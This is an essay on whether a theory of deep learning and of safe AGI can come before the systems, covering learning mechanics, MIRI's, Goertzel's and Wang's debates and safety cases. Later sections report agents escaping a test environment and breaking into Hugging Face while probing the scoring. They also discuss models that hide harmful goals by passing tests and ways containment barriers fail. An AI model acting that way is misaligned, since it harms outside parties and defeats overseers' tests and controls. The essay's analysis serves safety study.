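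This led to the prediction that if a narrow and a wide network train alike, the best learning rate for one should also be the best for the other. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual rules, but stayed nearly constant under the new ones.

Searching for good settings on small models can be much cheaper than searching on the large model. If the search takes 50 trials, it costs as much as 50 full training runs on the large model, but only half a run on small models that each cost 1 per cent as much to train.

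The early version of the theory described the lazy networks very accurately, and theorists learned a lot about them before concluding that they were the wrong networks to study. The mature version describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but engineers use networks of modest width. Simon and colleagues say that the theory doesn't fully explain why the settings carry over so well at those sizes. Someone might also have found the rules by trial and error, or from a toy calculation like the one above. So the case shows that theory can lead in deep learning, but not that the theory has to be elaborate.

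Simon and colleagues describe further cases in which theorists and experimenters helped each other:

| Finding | Where it began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step leaves training nearly unchanged | A practical rule, 2017 | Theorists derived it by treating training as a random motion, and in 2022 worked out a different rule for more complicated training methods |
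| Late in training, a network that sorts images into classes represents those in each class almost identically | Experiments, 2020 | In 2021 theorists showed that this arrangement gives the lowest loss under common conditions |
| Certain combinations of parameters stay constant during training | Mathematics of simplified networks, 2014 | By 2021 theorists had traced the effect to symmetries and found similar constants in realistic networks |

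All three results concern how networks train, and none predicts what a trained network will be able to do, which is what most people would want from a theory of AGI.

### Will there be a theory of deep learning?

Simon and colleagues, 14 researchers at universities and research institutes, predict a theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics". They are optimistic mainly because nothing about a neural network is hidden. Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations, but a programmer writes the rule by which a network changes and can record every parameter at every step. The difficulty is that billions of parameters affect one another.

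Simon and colleagues think theorists can handle the complexity as physicists handle a gas, by predicting averages instead of following each molecule. Many of them suspect that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather forecast calculated on a grid approximates continuous air. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and say it would fail if somebody showed that being finite gives networks a general benefit that nothing else can provide. The hypothesis is probably the nearest thing the field has to a single unifying idea. But they also list ten open problems that they hope theorists will solve in the next decade, and they don't suggest that the hypothesis would solve all ten.

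The first objection to Simon and colleagues is that researchers have sought a theory of neural networks for decades, yet, as they admit, theory still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are fair reasons for patience, given how long thermodynamics and quantum theory took, but they aren't evidence that a theory is coming.

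Critics also doubt that theorists can work up from the simple networks they can solve to a large language model. A standard example of a simple network is the deep linear network, which can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add them up. It leaves out the steps that let an ordinary network represent complicated relationships, but it still learns the strongest patterns in its data first, as more realistic networks often do. Simon and colleagues accept that building up to language models will take a long time. They expect partial theories to be useful before then, as scaling laws and the maximal update parametrization already are. But scaling laws are mostly curves fitted to data, so few successes clearly came from theory.

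Another objection is that people care about what a system does, and a theory of its parameters is too detailed to explain that. Simon and colleagues reply that learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for the parts of a trained network that carry out particular tasks, would be the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be the psychology. They think all three are necessary. That seems right, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. Physicists understood atoms very well by 1930 and could not use that knowledge to predict a patient's behaviour. With a finished learning mechanics, engineers might know how to train a network efficiently and still be unable to say when it will fail.

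Others want a theory of data more than a theory of networks. A network can generalise only because the world has patterns it can learn, and nobody has a good general description of those patterns. Simon and colleagues want both theories. The dispute over scaling exponents is partly about which theory will explain more, and the answer should become clearer as researchers test predictions on larger models.

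A theory of parts of deep learning is already forming, so the forecast in their title will probably come true in some form. It is much less clear that the result will be a complete theory of AGI, because even the theory's supporters aim to explain how one kind of machine learns and don't try to define general intelligence.

### Did AGI come before its theory?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment arguing that current language models already have human-level intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that it came out of a year of discussion between four academics at UC San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the linguist Leon Bergen, the data science and policy researcher David Danks, and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, who described double descent. Turing asked in 1950 whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation, and Johnson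 writes that "that future is here".

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, respond to such claims by arguing that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing a model with one isolated person leaves out much of what makes people intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as the whole of intelligence. It is a weaker argument against the claim that AGI exists, because a machine could learn and solve problems across the human range without being intelligent in the way a society is.

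LeCun also disagrees, and he is unlikely to underrate neural networks. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

If the *Nature* Comment is right that AGI already exists, then AGI came before its theory, and the field's most important invention fits the pattern LeCun described in 2017. LeCun would still be wrong that AGI has not arrived. Deutsch's claim that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough first would be false. Theory could no longer come before the first AGI, though it could still come before more capable ones.

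If LeCun is right, AGI is still to come, and theorists could in principle reach it before experimenters do. The theorists' work on neural networks could still be useful, because LeCun has objected to language models, not to deep learning, and a theory of how networks train would probably apply to other kinds of network too.

Without an agreed definition of intelligence, the two sides can accept all the same test results and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

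### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may help to develop the theory of whichever machine turns out to matter. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. The estimate warrants caution because Anthropic was assessing its own product and used its own models to rate the work. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show what share of the ideas came from Claude.

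Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested the ideas more directly by giving AI agents research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The original authors judged the two results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they are consistent with the view that AI systems can already run experiments and still struggle to produce research that experts accept.

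Simon and colleagues think it unlikely that AI systems working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. They expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. Even a much better AI researcher would have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes twelve months, half of it spent waiting for training runs that nobody can hasten, and half on reading, thinking and programming. If AI systems do the second half ten times faster, it takes 0.6 months instead of six, and the project takes 6.6 months. In general, if a fraction f of the time can't be shortened and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole speeds up by

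1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

With f at 0.5 and s at 10, this is 1.8. Infinitely fast thinking would only raise it to 2.

But the fraction f can change. Good theory, such as the maximal update parametrization, lets researchers replace a large experiment with a small one, and scaling laws let them stop an unpromising line of work early. With more computers, they can run more experiments at once. If the waiting in this project fell from six months to three, the whole project would take 3.6 months, which is 3.3 times faster than at first. But some effects appear only in large models, and researchers have to train a large model to find them.

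So a theory that grows in steps could still seem to arrive suddenly. If a complete theory needs 40 rounds of experiment and revision, and researchers now finish one a year, it would take 40 years. If they worked 1.8 times as fast, it would take about 22.

Now suppose each improvement in AI also shortens the experiments, so that the number of rounds doubles every year: one in the first year, two in the second, then four, eight and sixteen. Researchers would finish 31 rounds in five years and the remaining nine in just over three months. The last 20 of the 40 rounds would take less than a year. Someone who didn't follow the field would see almost nothing for four years and then a finished theory, and might well credit it to whoever completed the last round. But the researchers would still have needed all 40 rounds, each depending on the results of the one before.

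## Can the theory be finished before the systems are built?

The theory-first view begins with the worry that an experiment with AGI could fail so badly that nobody would be left to learn from it. If a complete theory takes many rounds of experiment and revision, somebody has to be able to start again after each failure. Otto Lilienthal died after a glider crash in 1896, but the Wright brothers were still able to learn from his work.

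### A test that nobody could repeat

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of the argument in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People have learned to cope with epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents by trial and error. Bostrom argues that this can't work for existential risks, so people have to foresee them and pay to prevent them.

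His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated beforehand that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, which they could do because they had already learned from much smaller experiments how atomic nuclei behave. But such calculations can leave something out. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside the bomb would hardly react.

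The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, applied the same reasoning to AGI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe an intelligence explosion that starts when a machine can do AI research as well as people can. They accept that the easiest improvements would come first and later ones might be harder. But they expect plenty of spare hardware by then, so the machine could run many fast copies of itself and might become far more intelligent than people before anyone had adequate safety measures.

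The danger they describe could come from a machine with almost any goal, even without malice, because it could find a use for energy that people need to survive. It might also behave well while it was weak, because people would destroy it if they knew its goal. Early tests could therefore be misleading, and by the time a test gave the right answer, it could be too late to act on the result.

The Institute's solution was "Friendly AI", a machine with benevolent goals that stay the same as it improves itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for a guarantee about what an AGI was trying to do, including how it would rewrite itself, but not a proof of what it would achieve. They compared such a machine to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could have proved from Deep Blue's program that it would win, but a programmer could check that it was searching for winning positions.

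They wanted a guarantee because a self-improving machine might make a million changes to its code, one after another. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive all the changes is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

To raise this to 99 per cent, engineers would have to reduce the risk to about one in 100 million per change. With testing alone, they would need about 300 million trial changes without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was that low, and the trials would have to resemble the changes the machine later made. A proof could cover all the changes at once. But the risks add up this way only if engineers can't notice a bad change and restore the previous version.

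The Institute's view was close to the one-insight view in one respect, because Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight. But they conceded to the other side that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI got closer, and they recommended starting with research whose benefits would build up over time. The practical question is then how close researchers can safely get to advanced AI.

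### Goertzel's programme

In October 2010 Goertzel published a blog post against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone. He accepted that AGI might be dangerous but thought nobody had shown that disaster was nearly certain. He proposed to proceed in four steps:

1. Build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and household robots.
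2. Study how they think and how they behave ethically.
3. Form a theory of AGI's intelligence and ethics from both concepts and experimental data.
4. Use the theory to decide whether to go on to more powerful systems or to pause.

Goertzel's plan combines the view behind his reply to Deutsch with a decision about safety. He also wants a theory before anyone takes the most dangerous step, so his view is less opposed to the theory-first view than it looks. He disagrees with the Institute about whether the early systems would be safe to study and whether researchers would learn enough from them about the later ones. His plan also depends on people being able to stop at the fourth step if the theory implies they should.

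In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel complained that the Institute had never written out a clear argument for the Scary Idea. Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, shared the complaint. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel said that the Institute's arguments supported only the weaker claim that superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone. He admitted that his own case had the same weakness, because he felt strongly that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly but could argue only that it might.

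Goertzel added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping somebody else's takes either an extremely strong argument or a lot of hysteria. That accurately describes how people behave, but it is a poor rule for projects whose failures are permanent. The possibility that an AGI might kill everyone outweighs the possibility that it might be benevolent, unless waiting would also do great harm. Goertzel thinks it would, since he hopes AGI will help to end ageing, disease and material scarcity.

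Goertzel developed his alternative with Joel Pitt, a colleague on OpenCog. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubt that anyone can prove an AGI friendly. Mathematicians would probably need dramatic advances in several fields, and someone would have to define friendliness formally. Moral philosophers have struggled with similar problems for centuries. If the proof depended on the machine's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, and physicists don't yet have a complete theory of it. Goertzel and Pitt therefore try only to improve the odds that an AGI will be friendly.

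Goertzel and Pitt recommend advancing AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together. At each stage, researchers would re-examine their ideas using the new data and change their designs where necessary. This works only if progress is slow enough to leave time for the revisions. To gain that time, Goertzel and Pitt consider building an "AGI Nanny", a machine of at least human intelligence that would watch over the world and prevent anyone from creating something more advanced too soon. They acknowledge that the Nanny might behave unpredictably, and that it is unclear how it could come to power ethically. Building it would also require major advances in AGI, so people would need much of the missing theory before the Nanny could give them more time to work on it.

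Their more practical suggestion is to start building early, while computers are slow. Turning the same ideas into a working AGI then takes longer, which gives the people working on ethics more time. In 2012 they thought practical AGI work was "in no danger of outpacing associated ethical theorizing". But early success attracts money and people. If builders use the extra years to move faster, dangerous systems arrive sooner and the theorists gain nothing.

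Goertzel and Pitt didn't expect governments to slow AGI research. They argued that once some achievement had convinced the public that human-level AGI was near, a country that banned the research would fall behind those that didn't, and violations would be harder to detect than nuclear tests. The Institute largely agreed at the time. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, which was one of their reasons for working on Friendly AI instead.

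### Raising a machine

Wang went further than Goertzel. In April 2012 Muehlhauser told him that people should speed up research on AGI safety and slow down research on AGI's abilities, so that a safe AGI would come first. Wang replied that people who don't know how to build an AGI have no chance of knowing how to make it safe.

Wang's reason comes from his definition of intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and time. Such a system uses its beliefs to work out new goals from old ones, and its beliefs depend on its experience, so the goals it ends up with may not follow logically from those it started with. For example, a household robot told to prevent accidents might come to treat keeping people indoors as a goal. Even if its goals never changed, a system could do harm through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. Wang thought designers could guarantee a system's behaviour only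 by fixing its knowledge and resources as well as its goals, which would make it an ordinary computer program rather than an intelligent system.

So he expected safety to come mainly from education, by which he meant controlling the system's experience, especially early on. He didn't think anyone could prove a good theory of this education in advance. Researchers would learn most of it by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as many people learn to educate children.

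Muehlhauser answered that most of the open problems in AI safety didn't require anyone to know how to build an AGI. One is working out what humans want, which has to be done before anyone can tell a machine to do it. People contradict themselves and one another, and researchers can study how to get a coherent set of preferences from them before there is a machine to use it. Kenneth Arrow set a good precedent in economics in the early 1950s, when he proved, without needing a machine, that no voting rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Anyone who wants a machine to serve all of humanity will have to deal with this result.

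Muehlhauser also doubted that an advanced AGI's final goals would drift. An AGI is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to protect its final goals even while it changes its plans for reaching them.

Muehlhauser and Wang were partly talking about different problems. Builders could use a theory of human preferences to choose a machine's goals, and Muehlhauser is right that they can start developing one now. But they would still have to work out how to make a particular design adopt those goals and keep them. Wang has a much stronger case on that problem, because the answer depends on how the design learns. Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time and might be incoherent, but added that problems often look this way before a few key insights make them clearer.

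The comparison with children is less reassuring than Wang suggests. Children are born with human emotions, which parents rely on without having to understand them, and they stay weaker than their parents for years. A baby AGI might lack both advantages. Wang said that education couldn't guarantee safety. If nobody can know beforehand whether an AGI will be safe, that could be a reason to build small ones and learn from them, or to build none. The choice depends on how much damage a badly educated one could do.

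### Programs as experiments

The idea of learning about intelligence by building programs is much older than these arguments. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built the General Problem Solver, set it out in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They considered each new program an experiment. Researchers use it to investigate a question about nature, and its behaviour gives them clues to the answer.

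Newell and Simon pointed out that a program is easier to study than most things in science, because its builder can look inside it and connect what it does with how it is made. Researchers don't need to build a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to learn that it fails when there are too many possible steps, if they can see in one copy why it fails.

Newell and Simon treated their own theory in the same way. They proposed that a physical system that manipulates symbols has what it needs for general intelligence, and that no other kind of system does. They called this an empirical hypothesis that later evidence could disprove. Researchers would test it by building such systems and by studying how people think. This is largely the co-development view, in which a bold idea guides experiments and is kept, revised or dropped depending on the results.

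Two things have changed since 1976. The builder of a large neural network can look inside it, but finds billions of numbers and usually can't tell which of them produced a mistake. Programs can also now do more outside their own computers while researchers are studying them. They could do little in 1976, so Newell and Simon had no need to ask whether the experiment was safe to run.

### What became of the theoretical programme

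MIRI spent much of the 2010s on the theory of safe AGI. In December 2020 its leaders announced that a set of research directions begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a year-end update, MIRI (2024) mentions that as it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022, it scaled back its ambitions for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In January 2024 MIRI called it "very unlikely" that researchers in the field would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That spring it said its new top priority was public communication and policy change, though it still supported some technical research. By December it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend research on the most advanced AI systems.

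These statements are good evidence that a complete theory of safe AGI is hard to reach by working on theory first, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. MIRI was small, with a few dozen people searching and spending of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. A few thousand people might have succeeded. MIRI also took its own approach to the theory, and a different one might have worked better.

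MIRI's verdict covers the whole field of alignment, much of which was studying real language models by 2024, so MIRI was not conceding that the experimenters had been right. It still wants people to understand AGI before they build it, and has changed its mind mainly about how to get the time to do so. In 2010 it worked on theory partly because a treaty would be hard to enforce. By 2024 it had become more hopeful about a treaty than about finishing the theory.

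Goertzel's plan has gone only partly as he described it. Companies built systems with a wide range of abilities, and researchers study how those systems reason and misbehave. Developers shape the systems' behavior largely through training, which is a little like the education Wang had in mind. But no one has produced the theory that was supposed to come third, and the companies keep building more powerful systems without it.

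### Failures people can recover from

Developing the theory and the systems together works when researchers can recover from their failures. Suppose a project runs 40 rounds of experiment, each with a 1 per cent chance of a failure that nobody can recover from. The chance of completing all 40 is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. If the risk per round is 0.1 per cent, the chance of completing them all rises to about 96 per cent.

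The risk would probably change from round to round. If researchers start at 1 per cent and learn enough each time to halve the risk, the total never rises above 2 per cent, however many rounds they need. But if the systems become dangerous faster than the theory improves, the total can grow quickly. Suppose the risk starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every round. After ten rounds the total is about 10 per cent, and about half of it comes from the tenth round. The first nine rounds have a 95 per cent chance of passing without an unrecoverable failure, so a good record would be little evidence that the next round is safe.

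Researchers can learn from smaller failures that the risk is growing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

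People recovered from this failure, and other developers can learn from the published reports, as the co-development view says they should. But the attack also undermines an assumption that Goertzel and Wang both need, that researchers can study an early system without exposing everyone else to it. A test environment is safe only if its designers have correctly predicted what the system inside it can do, so they need some theory of the system before they can safely run the experiments that are supposed to produce the theory.

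### What a small system reveals about a large one

Researchers also need to be able to learn about larger systems from small ones. Physicists in 1945 could rule out a bomb igniting the atmosphere because a nucleus behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a bomb. AI developers have scaling laws that predict a large model's error, but nothing comparable to predict whether it will deceive them.

Deception is especially difficult because it affects the test as well as the system. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has harmful goals. A safe model always passes a certain test, while a harmful model fails it 80 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to

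(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent

If a more capable harmful model recognises the test and always passes it, both kinds of model give the same result, and the chance stays at 50 per cent however many times the developer repeats the test. A test that worked well on small models can therefore become useless on a larger one, and the developer can't tell from the results. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried about this in 2010. Developers may be able to get around the problem by also examining the network's internal calculations, which is the advantage Newell and Simon saw in programs. This will work only if developers can interpret what they find.

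Experiments on current models are still very useful, and AI systems can now do some of them. In a study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, where a model does something its developers didn't intend. If work like this becomes reliable, it could make rounds of experiments much shorter. But an automated researcher has to be able to measure a failure to tell whether a change has reduced it. Success on failures that people can already measure is therefore weak evidence that automated researchers could mitigate failures that first appear in more capable systems, or that a system hides.

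### Making the argument before the training run

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations in the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are adequate, and a regulator can reject the explanation.

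This is a partial return to argument before experiment. Developers usually do most of their testing after training a model, but the July attack happened during a test. A developer making a safety case before training would have to argue that the model won't gain certain dangerous abilities, or that if it does, the developer can contain it and will notice any escape attempt in time.

Such an argument can look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer has three barriers against an escape, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 8,000 (0.05³). But if an agent clever enough to get past one barrier can usually get past the others, the figure could be close to one in 20. The developer can't tell which figure is more accurate without knowing a good deal about how the agent works.

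A safety case requires much less than the Institute wanted in 2010. It covers one training run under stated conditions, and most of its evidence would come from experiments on earlier systems, so it depends on co-development for its premises. Someone other than the developer also needs to judge it, because a company that has already paid for the computers has a strong reason to find its own argument convincing. When nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, the case has to rest mostly on containment and monitoring, and the agents in July got past the containment OpenAI was relying on.
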